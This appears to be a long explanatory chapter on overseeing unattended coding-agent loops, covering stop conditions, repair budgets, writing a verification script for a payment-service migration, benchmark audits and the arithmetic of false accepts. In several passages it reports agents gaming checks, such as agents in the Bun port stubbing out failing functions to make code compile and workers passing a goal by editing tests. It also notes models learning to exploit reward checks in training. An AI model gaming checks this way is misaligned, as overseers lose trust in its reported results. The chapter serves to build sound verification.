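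Bhardwaj and colleagues separate REJECT from INCAPACITY by asking who owns the faulty file. If the worker's code doesn't compile, the gate should reject it and return the error so that the worker can fix it. If the recorded payments that the gate uses are unreadable, the gate should report incapacity, since the worker may not touch them. The researchers found 24 checkers in their own catalogue that got this wrong and ended the run over an empty or malformed file that the worker could have fixed. (INCAPACITY is not the same as the "impossible" verdict in Claude Code, which means that the judge understands the condition and believes the worker can never meet it.)

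A single loop with a limit of *m* attempts ends after at most *m*, provided that each run of the worker and the gate ends. It is harder to prove that a job ends when it has several steps and a failure in one can reopen an earlier one. Suppose the worker first writes an adapter for the new library, then moves the call sites, then updates the handling of declined cards. If the declined-card step fails because the adapter hides the new error, the harness has to reopen the adapter step, rerun the steps that depend on it, and restore the attempts they used.

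This refilling can make the job endless. If every step has its own allowance of repairs, and reopening a step refills that allowance, two steps can keep sending work back with both counters showing credit. (Allowances that nothing refilled would eventually run out.) Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore use one repair budget, *R*, for the whole run, and never refill it. If step *v* may take *m*ᵥ attempts in each round, the total number of attempts is at most:

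(*R* + 1) × Σ *m*ᵥ

The "+ 1" is the first round, before any repair. Suppose the adapter gets 2 attempts, the call sites 8 and the declined cards 2, or 12 per round in total. With two repairs allowed, the worst case is (2 + 1) × 12 = 36 attempts. If each run of the test suite takes ten minutes, testing would take six of the nine hours and leave five minutes of editing per attempt. With four repairs, the worst case is 60 attempts, and testing alone would take ten hours. The owner can calculate the worst case before she starts the run, though the real total will usually be lower because a repair reruns only the reopened step and those that depend on it.

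The researchers also stop a loop after a set number of attempts without progress. They measure progress by the gate's evidence, such as the number of remaining errors, rather than by the worker's activity. If the limits are ten attempts in total and three in a row without progress, a worker that last made progress on its second attempt has to stop after its fifth. In four tests with a scripted worker, the loop stopped where the formula predicted. These tests checked the controller's arithmetic and involved no AI agent, but they were worth doing because, in an earlier version, the rule had never fired for workers that ran as separate programs. The software had compared their files with a snapshot that it never refreshed. The owner of the payment service can test the limits she has set before going to bed by giving the loop a worker that does nothing.

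A limit on attempts does not limit the length of each attempt, so Bhardwaj and colleagues also enforce the time and token ceilings while the worker is running. They reserve part of the declared budget for a written handoff, so that a worker that reaches the limit still leaves usable notes. They never cut off a gate, because an unfinished test gives no verdict, so the run may end late by the length of one gate.

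None of this makes the worker succeed. In one loop during the research, the agent program was returning empty output, so every run used all its attempts and halted correctly. For a run that ends in DONE, the proof guarantees that the gate passed every step, but not that it was right to do so. Such errors were measured separately.

### A weak and a strong condition for the payment service

The owner's original instruction amounts to this:

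```
Move the payment service to the new library version
and keep going until the tests pass.
```

A worker can satisfy it with 60 broken call sites or an edited test, and has no permitted way to report that the job is impossible. Anthropic recommends adding a measurable end state, a stated way to prove it and constraints on what must not change. OpenAI adds boundaries on the files and tools the worker may use, a rule for choosing the next attempt and a condition for stopping when blocked. A stronger version for the payment service would be:

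```
OUTCOME: All 200 call sites in callsites.json use the new
library version.

PROOF: After the last edit, ./check.sh exits 0 and prints
"0 old calls, 0 failures". It builds the service, runs the full
test suite, searches for old calls, and replays the recorded
payments, including declined cards, on both versions.
Show its full output.

CONSTRAINTS: Edit only the payment service. Do not change
tests/, recordings/, callsites.json or check.sh. Do not skip
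tests or suppress errors from the library.

METHOD: Move up to ten call sites at a time and run the tests for
the files you changed. Save the work and add a line to progress.md.
Run check.sh after every 20 call sites.

LIMITS: Stop at 06:30, after 30 runs of check.sh, or after three
runs in a row in which neither count has fallen.

IF BLOCKED: Stop and write blocked.md. List the call sites still to
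move, what you tried, the output of the last check, and the decision
or access you need. This is an acceptable way to end the run.
```

"Show its full output" is there because the evaluator behind `/goal` can't open the results itself. Stopping at 6:30 leaves half an hour for a last check and the handoff. The progress rule is looser than one Osmani uses for tuning a web page, where every turn must improve a measurement and two turns without improvement end the run. A migration can break 30 tests before it fixes them, so two turns without improvement don't necessarily mean the worker is stuck.

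The text alone enforces very little, so the harness should keep the clock and count the runs, and the check should run from a copy that the worker cannot edit. The permitted failure needs some enforcement too, because a worker with an approved way out may give up as early as many agents did in Multi-step SWE. The harness can reject `blocked.md` until its own check has shown no progress three times in a row, unless the worker needs access that only the owner can grant.

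## Writing a check that captures the task

The stop condition for the payment service relies on `check.sh`, which the owner still has to write. She wants the service to take payments correctly through the new library, and no script can measure that directly. A script can count failing tests or remaining calls to the old library, but the loop will stop when those counts reach zero, even if customers' payments fail.

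### Why one kind of check is rarely enough

The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, needs checks that can score huge numbers of attempts during training. Its paper *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes every check as a proxy for what a person intends. The paper argues that this proxy is incomplete from the start, because people often can't state everything they expect until they see an example that violates it. Training then widens the gap, because a model rewarded for passing a check learns to pass it even where the check departs from what the person intended.

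The team wants a check to be scalable, faithful to what the user wants, and robust, meaning that its verdicts remain reliable on unusual inputs and against a model that is getting better at exploiting it. It argues that most checks meet only two of these criteria. Unit tests (small automated tests of individual pieces of code) are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of what the user wants. A language model acting as judge is scalable and faithful but easier to exploit. Expert review is faithful and robust but too slow to use everywhere.

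The team also cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about properties of what a program does, not how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. This rules out a universal checker, but it doesn't stop an owner from checking one payment service against one list of requirements, so the theorem supports the argument less than the measurements do.

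An overnight loop optimizes against a check less than training does, because the loop runs `check.sh` perhaps 30 times and the worker doesn't learn from it permanently. But the worker still reads the reported failures and edits until there are none, so it doesn't give the same attention to requirements that the check omits.

### What each kind of check can show

| Kind of check | What a pass shows | A payment fault it can miss |
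|---|---|---|
| Build and type checks | The code compiles and its parts fit together | A call site that catches the new error and ignores it |
| Example tests | Chosen inputs give the expected outputs | A kind of payment for which nobody wrote a test |
| Property tests | A stated rule held for every generated input | A fault that breaks none of the stated rules |
| Comparison with a reference implementation | Two programs agreed on the inputs tried | A mistake that both programs make |
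| Replay of recorded behaviour | The new version did what the old one did in the recorded cases | A case that never came up during recording |
| Benchmark with a correctness condition | The output was right and the speed sufficient on the measured inputs | Slow responses under a load that nobody measured |
| Written rubric | A judge found each listed quality in the work | A quality missing from the list, or one the judge misread |

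In a language with strict types, the compiler would report every call site that uses the old function name or lacks the new argument. That covers two of the library's three changes with almost no effort, but it may not cover the third, the new error for declined cards.

Code can compile and still not work, as Jarred Sumner found in May 2026 when he had agents translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using about 16,000 compiler errors as a work list for 64 agents. The agents were told to get every part to compile, and they began replacing functions that had errors with empty stubs. They stopped after Sumner added a rule for the agents that reviewed the changes. When the code passed the compiler's checks, it still would not link into a program, and once it did, it crashed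 on starting.

An example test is reliable only if its expected values are correct. When the Qwen Team reviewed programming tasks built from real code changes, it found tests that had nothing to do with the described task and tests that required a typo in the output. The pipeline that produced these tasks requires the tests to fail on the old code and pass on the corrected code, which shows that they can distinguish the two versions but not that they match the instructions. Faulty tasks were also much more common among those that a Qwen model never solved. If a test fails all night, the test itself may be wrong, so the owner should read it before blaming the worker.

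A property test checks a rule against many generated inputs. For the payment service, one rule could be that no order ships without a successful charge, and another that no order is charged twice. The owner can write both without reading the library's manual, so she won't repeat the worker's misreading of it. Bun's developers use a rule of this type, that a parser (the part of a program that reads structured text) must not crash. This rule is weak because a parser can return the wrong answer without crashing. Still, according to Sumner, the parsers had run 100 billion times on automatically generated inputs, which led to around 15 proposed fixes.

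For work on speed, Multi-step SWE, the benchmark of long programming jobs, multiplies two conditions so that a fast wrong answer earns nothing:

*r* = *c* × *v*

Here *c* is 1 if the outputs are correct and 0 otherwise, and *v* is 1 if the speedup exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Zeng and colleagues define the speedup as the geometric mean over the measured functions and count any function that became slower as unchanged. If one function becomes nine times faster and another takes twice as long, the speedup is √(9 × 1) = 3. If the slowdown were counted, it would be √(9 × 0.5) ≈ 2.1. An owner who cannot accept a slowdown anywhere needs a separate limit for each function.

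Rubrics are for qualities that a program can't easily test, such as whether a web page looks right. The Qwen Team had models score pages from 671 tasks using screenshots, source code and checklists averaging 25.9 items. The scores ranked eight page-writing models much as human annotators did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.905, where 1 means an identical order. But in 15,698 head-to-head comparisons, the scores matched the human verdict only 34% to 41% of the time. The model judges therefore seem less faithful to human judgment on individual pieces of work than the team's scheme suggests, and good rankings over hundreds of tasks are little help to an owner deciding whether to accept one piece.

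### Building the check from a source the worker did not write

Zeng and colleagues wrote a check for each of the 574 steps in Multi-step SWE. Wherever possible, they built the instruction and the check from the same existing material, so that the agent would not fail for breaking a rule it was never given.

Where a published standard existed, the check was its official conformance tests, such as those for the Lua language. For a new database engine that had to behave like SQLite, the check compared the engine's output with SQLite's own. For a migration, the check replayed recordings of the original application's behavior against the new version. The expected results differed from the recordings only where the instructions documented a change.

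These checks test the program almost entirely from outside, through its commands, network protocol or file formats, so an agent can organise the code differently from the reference solution without penalty. The few checks that read source code enforce rules stated in the instructions, such as removing an old interface.

For the payment service, a replay check passes even if the worker does nothing, because the old service is still there and reproduces its own recordings. Zeng and colleagues handle this by including cases that the previous step's code fails. In migrations, they also query the running application for the framework version it has loaded, instead of relying on a configuration file. A test run can also pass because most of its tests never started, so the step fails if any test group runs fewer cases than it declares.

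The hidden tests in Multi-step SWE are held-out tests, which the worker can't see or edit. The owner can copy the benchmark's split between public and hidden tests by giving the loop half of her recorded payments and saving the rest for one run at the end. She shouldn't return failures from the saved half to the worker, because after a few rounds it would fit its code to those cases too.

Expert engineers reviewed every task in Multi-step SWE twice, yet Zeng and colleagues warn that some checks may still miss a fault or reject correct work. An owner with an afternoon to prepare can't match that effort, but she has a working service to record, and the company that makes the library has presumably documented its errors.

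### What a million assertions missed

The Bun port is a good test of how much a long job can rely on an existing test suite. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner, who works there, used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 for the port. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, but its tests were in TypeScript, so they could also run against the Rust version. Willison called this a crucial enabling factor because the tests could serve as a conformance suite.

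The suite had 60,624 tests on Debian Linux, which made 1,386,826 assertions. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in the two days after the first run on the project's build servers. The port took 11 days, and Sumner merged it on 14 May after the whole suite passed on all six platforms. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he checked by hand that the tests were really running.

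By 8 July the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, which are faults that the old version did not have. Sumner explains four of them:

- A call that registered files for automatic reloading sat inside an assertion. Rust removes such assertions from release builds, so the call disappeared with it, while debug builds worked.
- The old version ignored a stray last byte in one kind of text file. The new version crashed on it.
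- A placeholder number left in the code cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded it.
- A change in how the program handled colour codes added a letter to a package name on screen, turning "oxfmt" into "oxfmtr".

A test for these faults would have needed the release build, an odd number of bytes, an enormous project or the exact text on the screen. More assertions about ordinary cases wouldn't have helped. The payment service could have the same kind of fault if, for example, its test settings turn off the retries it uses in production.

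Nineteen is only the number known by July, when the Rust version was still a preview for most users. But Claude Code had been running on it since 17 June, and Sumner writes that barely anyone noticed. The result also doesn't show what the suite would have achieved on an unattended run, because he spent most of the 11 days reading output and correcting the loops, and two review agents examined each change.

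The suite was too strict in at least one place. A test fed Bun a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting and required an error. The Rust version used less memory per level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. The expected error depended on a limitation of the old program. A worker told to satisfy every test might have put the limitation back.

### How often respected checks are wrong

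SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source project and runs the tests that accompanied the original fix. In 2024, 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks for OpenAI. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution and 38.3% for unclear problem statements, with some tasks flagged for both. The flags were the developers' judgements, so 61.1% isn't the rate at which the tests rejected correct work. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the screening discarded 68.3% of the tasks. That left roughly 540, from which OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

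A year after the screening, 26 of the 500 tasks (5.2%) still had tests that accepted wrong patches (proposed sets of changes to the code), according to Zhang and colleagues. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, and Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line, went through the same cycle of release, outside audit and repair.

Zhang and colleagues also audited six benchmarks themselves. They ran solutions of known quality, including reference solutions with a piece removed, and checked whether the benchmarks' verdicts were correct.

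| Benchmark | What the official check did | Tasks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one | 27 of 82 |
| τ²-bench | Accepted a run with a missing or altered step, or found nothing wrong in the database after a run that did nothing | 57 of 146 |
| DeepSWE | Gave full marks to a reference solution with one block of changes removed | 36 of 106 |
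| MCP-Atlas | Changed its verdict on identical input | 72 of 500 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Accepted damaged output that broke a requirement | 6 of 33 |
| TB-Science 0.1 | Accepted damaged output that broke a requirement | 3 of 39 |

The last two denominators count only tasks that the researchers could run and score properly in their own environment. The DeepSWE figure may be somewhat high because a reference solution can contain changes the task did not require. Even so, Zhang and colleagues considered DeepSWE's hand-written checks the strongest they examined.

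One task in Agents' Last Exam was to process customer transactions. Its check compared five totals but didn't test which customer each transaction belonged to, so a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer" got full marks. The payment owner could easily make a similar mistake by writing a check that compares only the night's takings.

Automated tests also miss much of what maintainers want from a change. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches to decide whether they would accept each one. The Decoder reports that the patches were for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, and that the maintainers would have rejected about half of those that had passed the automated tests. According to a daily.dev summary of the same name, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage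 points below the automated score.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each AI score by 68%, so that an acceptance rate of 34% would count as 50%. The baseline also weakens the Qwen Team's view that expert review is the reliable part of its scheme, since the maintainers would have sent back about 15 patches that their own projects had merged.

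METR asked the maintainers whether they rejected each patch mainly because it didn't work, broke other code or was poorly written. A poorly written patch may still work, so the gap doesn't measure the tests' false-accept rate. The patches came from models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both released in 2025, and later models may write code that maintainers like better. The payment owner should still expect some migrated call sites to pass every test but be unpleasant to maintain.

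### Tasks that come without a check

Many jobs have no test suite, reference program or recordings. For these, an agent can write the check. Zhang and colleagues built Veritas, a harness for this, and identified three reasons an ordinary coding agent does it badly. The agent may rely on information that won't be available when the check runs. The task description may leave out rules that everyone in the trade takes for granted. And the agent can't try the check on real attempts, because none exist yet.

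Veritas therefore begins by listing exactly what the check will have access to. It also provides a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline operations, which the agent can search when the check will have a record of the worker's actions. The third part is a set of nine writing principles, such as judging results instead of methods and making each test as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong. The harness then runs the finished check, usually on a result known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state. If the check crashes or accepts that result, the agent gets one chance to rewrite it.

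The researchers compared the generated checks with official ones whose verdicts they had first verified. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two checks agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8. The researchers counted a missing verdict as an error.

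When every harness used the same model, Veritas scored highest on all four benchmarks that could be scored by running code, from 0.465 on Terminal-Bench to 0.787 on τ²-bench. Its lead over the best ordinary harness was only 0.03 to 0.08. Two runs of Claude Code on τ²-bench with the same set-up differed by 0.083, so some of these leads could be luck. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, OpenAI's own Codex did better than Veritas on all three of these benchmarks with reported results.

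The type of error matters more to someone running a loop. On Terminal-Bench, the Veritas checks rejected 97% of the runs in which the agent had done nothing, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. A check like that would often send a worker back to repair finished code until the budget ran out. On τ²-bench, without the writing principles, the agent wrote more conditions and rejected more correct work. Kappa fell from 0.787 to 0.250, well below the 0.563 of the same coding agent without any of Veritas's additions.

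A good generated check can expose a wrong program without an answer key. In one scientific task, the agent had to write a program that locates damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals, and the supplied placeholder always returned the centre of the plate. An ordinary harness checked only that the answer was a point on the plate, so the placeholder passed. Veritas altered the signals to imitate damage at three points it chose and required an answer within 3 cm of each. The placeholder was 5.7 cm off and failed. The payment owner can do something similar by creating test orders whose correct totals she has worked out in advance.

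In a banking task, an employee had to verify a customer's identity before helping her. An ordinary harness accepted a conversation in which the customer had given her date of birth. Veritas required a new verification record in the bank's database, which the agent could not create just by talking. For the same reason, the payment check should look at what the service charged and shipped instead of searching its log for the word "success".

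Some qualities will still have no automatic check. For these, the Qwen Team proposes using people's reactions as the signal, and it analysed conversations between its company's engineers and a coding assistant. After the opening request, 20.0% of the engineers' messages were negative, 3.5% were positive and 76.6% were neutral. Clear verdicts were therefore uncommon even during the working day, and on an overnight run there is nobody to give one. The owner can let the loop finish the parts that a script can check and mark the rest for review in the morning.

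### A check for the payment service

The payment check can combine several of these kinds. Suppose the existing suite has 1,800 tests. In the script below, each tool prints the number of problems it found and returns an error only if it couldn't do its job:

```
#!/bin/bash
set -e                      # stop if any tool crashes
./build-from-source
old=$(./count-old-calls)
tests=$(./run-suite --expect 1800)
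replays=$(./replay recordings/ --allow changes.json)
unreached=$(./unreached-sites callsites.json)
fail=$((tests + replays + unreached))
echo "$old old calls, $fail failures"
[ "$old" -eq 0 ] && [ "$fail" -eq 0 ]
```

Without the `set -e` line, a tool that crashed would leave its count empty, and the script would treat that count as zero. The `--expect` option counts every missing test as a failure. The search for old calls prevents an untouched service from passing. A fuller version would return a separate exit code for INCAPACITY when the recordings or the test database are unavailable.

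The replay compares what each version charges, which orders it releases, what the customer sees and what it writes to the accounts. `changes.json` lists the few differences the owner permits, such as the new wording of an error in the log. She has to replay the recorded bank responses as network traffic, below the library, so that the real library reads them and raises its real error for a declined card. If the new version formats its traffic differently, the recordings won't match, and she will need a test account with the payment provider.

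The last count is the number of call sites that neither the suite nor the replay reached. The owner should run the whole script on the old service in the evening. It should report 200 old calls, no failed tests and no differences in the replay. If it reports 60 unreached call sites, she has to record or write cases for them before ten o'clock, because the worker is not allowed to edit the tests and the loop could never succeed without them.

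Reaching a call site doesn't prove that the check examined its result. The script also leaves out payments unlike any in the recordings, such as a refund in a currency that nobody used that month. It replays payments one at a time, so it could miss a double charge that happens only when two requests arrive together. It doesn't measure speed under heavy traffic or the readability of the new code. Because it treats the old service as correct, the new code would have to reproduce a long-standing error in the tax on gift cards to pass.

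## Measuring the check and what a pass is worth

Suppose the loop ends at 4:40 because `check.sh` passed. The owner knows the script has gaps, so she has to decide how far to trust the pass. That depends on how often the check gives a wrong result and how often the worker gets this kind of job right.

### From error rates to confidence

Let *q* be the share of attempts that are right. The false accept rate, *a*, is the share of wrong attempts that pass the check, and the false reject rate, *r*, is the share of right attempts that fail it. Right attempts that pass make up *q*(1 − *r*) of all attempts, and wrong attempts that pass make up (1 − *q*)*a*. The chance that accepted work is right is therefore:

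*q*(1 − *r*) / [*q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*a*]

Suppose a check rejects 5% of right attempts and accepts 5% of wrong ones, and the worker gets 30% of its attempts right. Out of 1,000 attempts, 300 are right and 285 of them pass, while 700 are wrong and 35 of them pass. So 285 of the 320 accepted attempts, or 89%, are right. If the job is so hard that the worker gets only 2% of its attempts right, the same check accepts 19 right attempts and 49 wrong ones out of 1,000, so only 28% of the accepted attempts are right.

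The table gives the chance that accepted work is right for other combinations, with *r* at 5% throughout.

| Share of attempts that are right | *a* = 1% | *a* = 5% | *a* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99.6% | 98% | 92% |
| 30% | 98% | 89% | 67% |
| 2% | 66% | 28% | 9% |

*Odds Law* (2026), a paper on building reliable systems from unreliable models, derives the same result in terms of odds. A pass multiplies the odds that the work is right by (1 − *r*)/*a*, which for the 5% check is 0.95/0.05 = 19. A clean report from the agent in Multi-step SWE multiplied the odds by only 1.4. But if the odds start at 2 to 98, even a factor of 19 raises them only to 38 to 98, or about a 28% chance that the work is right.

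The error rate *a* also affects the factor more than *r* does. Doubling *r* to 10% lowers the factor only from 19 to 18, while doubling *a* halves it to 9.5. False rejects mostly waste the owner's time, unless the worker damages good code while trying to respond to them.

She doesn't know *q* for her own job. If she took the 13.9% success rate on the migration tasks in Multi-step SWE as a rough starting point, a pass from the 5% check would leave her 75% confident that the payment service works.

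### Retrying until something passes

A loop gives the check many chances to make a mistake. Suppose the new library lacks something the service needs, so the task can't be done and every attempt is wrong. If *a* is 5%, the chance that the check rejects all of 50 attempts is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The other 92% of the time, the check passes a wrong attempt, and the loop stops and reports success.

The outcome is only a little better if the worker gets 2% of its attempts right. After 50 attempts, there is a 27% chance that the loop has accepted right work, a 70% chance that it has accepted wrong work, and a 3% chance that it has accepted nothing. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that, when attempts are independent, the first accepted attempt is wrong exactly as often as accepted attempts are in general. It also proves that the average number of attempts until the first acceptance is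 one divided by the share that the check accepts. Here the check accepts 6.8% of attempts, so the loop takes about 15 on average. Allowing more attempts raises the chance that the loop accepts something without making the accepted work more likely to be right.

In November 2024, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false accepts limit how accurate a weak model can become by producing solutions until one passes the tests, however much computing power is available. Some researchers had hoped this method would let weak models match strong ones. Stroebl and colleagues had models write short Python programs, used a benchmark's original tests as the check, and then ran a much larger set of tests to find which passing programs were correct. The weaker the model, the more of its passing programs were wrong. Some models could not have matched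 a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

Retrying looks worse still when tasks differ in difficulty, because the easy ones pass early and the hard ones are left. Stroebl and colleagues model this with values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model of the time. It succeeds on 87% of attempts at easy problems, which make up 58% of the set, and on 13% of attempts at the rest. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, a program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% for the second attempt and 38% for the fourth. Current models would do far better on these problems, but the reasoning applies to any mixture of easy and hard jobs. An owner should therefore trust a pass less the more attempts it took.

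How sure someone must be before accepting work depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If accepting wrong work does *c* times as much harm as accepting right work does good, accepting is worthwhile only when the chance that the work is right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). For *c* = 4, that threshold is 80%. In the experiments by Stroebl and colleagues with that ratio, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for each of four models. If goods shipped without payment would cost the owner 19 times what the migration saves her, she needs to be 95% sure, so the 89% from the first example is too low.

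Later work has replaced the two levels of difficulty with measured ones. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived an exact formula for the success of retrying and tested it on published results from 26 models. One of them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. With the measured solve rates, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. An owner therefore can't infer much about one particular job from an average success rate of 27%. If her job is like those 44 problems, almost any pass will be false.

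All these calculations assume that each wrong attempt at a task has an independent 5% chance of passing the check, but in a real loop the attempts are not independent. A worker may make the same mistake every time, and a check that always gives the same verdict on the same code will then either accept it the first time or reject it every time. Fifty identical wrong attempts therefore carry the same 5% risk as one. If the worker makes ten different mistakes, the risk that at least one passes is about 40%.

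The worker reads each failure and repairs real faults, so *q* rises from one attempt to the next. But the worker also learns from the failures what the check covers, and a growing share of the remaining faults are ones it can't detect, so *a* may rise too. Bhardwaj and colleagues expect this but have too few recorded attempts to measure it. They also object that reliability figures for agents usually omit the number of attempts allowed, although a loop that allows ten gives a poor check ten chances to pass faulty work.

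In the payment service, `check.sh` can't pass while any old calls remain, so if the worker runs it after every 20 call sites, the first nine runs can't produce a false pass. The other 21 of the 30 permitted runs would have a combined 66% chance of producing one if the job were impossible and the attempts independent. Making the worker stop after three attempts without progress, a limit the owner set to save money, lowers that chance to 14% and so makes a pass more believable.

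### Jobs with many steps

Small risks add up over a long job. If 20 steps all have to be right, and each accepted step is right 98% of the time, the chance that the whole job is right is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. The payment service has 200 call sites. If each is right 99% of the time, there is a 13% chance that all of them are, and even at 99.9% the chance is only 82%.

These figures also assume independence. Faults at call sites probably cluster, because one misreading of the manual can cause a fault everywhere the code handles a declined card. For the same average error rate, clustering makes it more likely that there are no faults at all, and it lets one good test expose many faults at once. Steps that build on each other behave differently, because an early fault spoils later work. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software multiplies the error rates of successive checks, which they call gates, but labels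 the result as assuming independence. They doubt that assumption, because a defect that one gate misses changes the input to the next, and gates in one collection tend to be written by the same people with the same habits.

A check after every step can stop a fault from spreading. It can also do harm, if the worker responds to false alarms by breaking steps that were right. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the trade-off. Let *p* be the chance that a step is right before the check, *g* the chance that the worker repairs a fault that the check finds, and *b* the chance that it damages a right step after a false alarm. In the notation used here, the chance that the step ends up right is:

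*p*(1 − *rb*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*g*

With *p* at 98%, both error rates at 5%, *g* at 80% and *b* at 10%, each step ends up right 99.0% of the time, and the chance that all 20 steps are right rises from 67% without the check to 82% with it. If *b* is 40% instead, that chance falls to 61%, which is worse than having no check. The check breaks even when *b* is about 31%. False rejects do this much damage because there are 49 right steps for every wrong one, so even a low false reject rate produces more false alarms than real ones.

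### Adding a second check

An owner who doesn't trust one check can require two. If each check accepts 5% of wrong work and rejects 5% of correct work, and their errors are independent, the pair accepts only 0.25% of wrong work (5% × 5%) but rejects 9.75% of correct work. The tradeoff is worthwhile. On the job where 2% of attempts are correct, the second check raises the chance that accepted work is correct from 28% to 88%.

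If the checks miss exactly the same faults, though, the second one contributes nothing, and 5% of wrong work still gets through. Most pairs fall somewhere between. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, describes the overlap by a correlation *ρ* between two checks' verdicts on wrong work. The share of wrong work that passes both is then:

*a*² + *ρa*(1 − *a*)

When *a* is 5% and *ρ* is 0.3, the result is 1.7%, nearly seven times the figure for independent checks. On the hard job, accepted work then has a just over 50% chance of being right.

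The error from assuming that checks are independent grows with every check added. Han simulated checks that each accept 30% of wrong answers, with a correlation of 0.3 and half of all answers right at the start. Five independent checks would leave 0.24% of accepted answers wrong, while the correlated ones left 4.7%, about 20 times as many. The wrong answers that get past four checks are mostly the ones that fool this kind of check, so a fifth of the same kind rarely stops them. If half of all answers are right at the start and one wrong answer in ten fools every check of a given kind, adding more of those checks can never make more than 91% of accepted answers right. The true correlation between an owner's checks could be higher or lower than in Han's simulation. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested real models and report that two copies of the same model in a handoff failed together on 90% of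 the missions on which either failed, though both copies were workers rather than a worker and its check.

Han concludes that varying the checks is better than adding more of them. For the payment service, a second set of recorded payments would probably have the same gaps as the first. A few live orders through the payment provider's test account would provide different evidence, because the response to a declined card would come from the provider rather than from the owner's recordings.

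Adding a second required check can't raise the false accept rate, however bad the new check is, because wrong work still has to pass the old one. It can't lower the false reject rate and may raise it, because right work that the old check rejects stays rejected and the new check may reject more. Bhardwaj and colleagues use this argument to justify adding a language model as a judge alongside a fixed script, since even a judge that accepts everything can't let through work that the script rejects. Their software requires approval from both and allows no other combination. If approval from either one were enough, adding the judge could raise the false accept rate.

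However, a pass can be worth less even when the false accept rate falls. Suppose the new check accepts half of all wrong work but only 40% of right work, perhaps because it rejects unusual coding styles. If the errors are independent, *a* falls from 5% to 2.5%, but the share of right work accepted falls from 95% to 38%. A pass now multiplies the odds that the work is right by about 15 instead of 19. If 30% of attempts are right, the chance that accepted work is right falls from 89% to 87%. Han shows that adding checks can eventually make most of the accepted work wrong if wrong answers that nearly always pass outnumber right answers that do.

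Running one check several times on the same code helps only if its mistakes vary from run to run. A script that compares two numbers will repeat its error every time. A model used as a judge may vary, and if it errs at random 5% of the time, a majority vote of three calls is wrong only 0.7% of the time. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this from drawing new answers until one passes, which is a search and doesn't make the check more reliable. It adds that repeated agreement doesn't show that a model is a sound judge. In data that Iyengar analysed, for example, a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were accepted by at least six of eight model judges, and a majority vote makes a false accept of such an answer more likely.

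### Planting defects to measure the error rates

None of these formulas is much use without a value for *a*. The owner can estimate it by damaging good work in known ways and counting how many damaged versions pass. Programmers have tested their test suites like this since 1978, under the name mutation testing. It takes four steps:

1. Start from work that is known to be right.
2. Make one change that makes it wrong, and record it as wrong before running the check.
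3. Run the check. The number of passes divided by the number of planted defects is the estimate of *a*.
4. Do the same with harmless changes, such as a renamed variable. The share that fail is the estimate of *r*.

The migrated service doesn't exist yet on the evening before the run, so the owner has to plant defects in the old one. She could let a declined card release an order, charge one type of refund twice, or drop the pence from payments in one currency. `check.sh` rejects the old service with or without these defects because of its 200 old calls, so she should look at the failure count instead. It should rise above zero for every defect.

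If none of *n* planted defects passes, the upper end of a standard 95% confidence interval for the false accept rate is 3.84/(*n* + 3.84). Twenty defects with no passes are therefore consistent with a rate as high as 16%. To get the limit below 5%, she needs 73 defects with no passes. At ten minutes for each run of the test suite, that would take more than 12 hours, so she would have to spread the runs over several machines or start days earlier.

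The choice of defects matters at least as much as the number. If the person who wrote the check also writes the defects, she will mostly think of faults she already had in mind when she wrote it. She also must not drop a defect because no test caught it. Mutation testers exclude harmless changes, but they are supposed to use the specification to decide which changes are harmless. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that if passing the check counts as a reason to exclude a defect, the measured false accept rate will be zero for every check, good or bad.

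Planted defects may also be easier to catch than the worker's own. Iyengar found that on three programming benchmarks, wrong programs by more capable models passed the tests more often than those by weaker models. A pass from a capable model can still be worth more, because fewer of its programs are wrong. Han argues that only the worker's own errors give a true measure of the check. The owner can collect some by keeping the faulty versions from earlier runs, including every one that passed the check before somebody found the fault.

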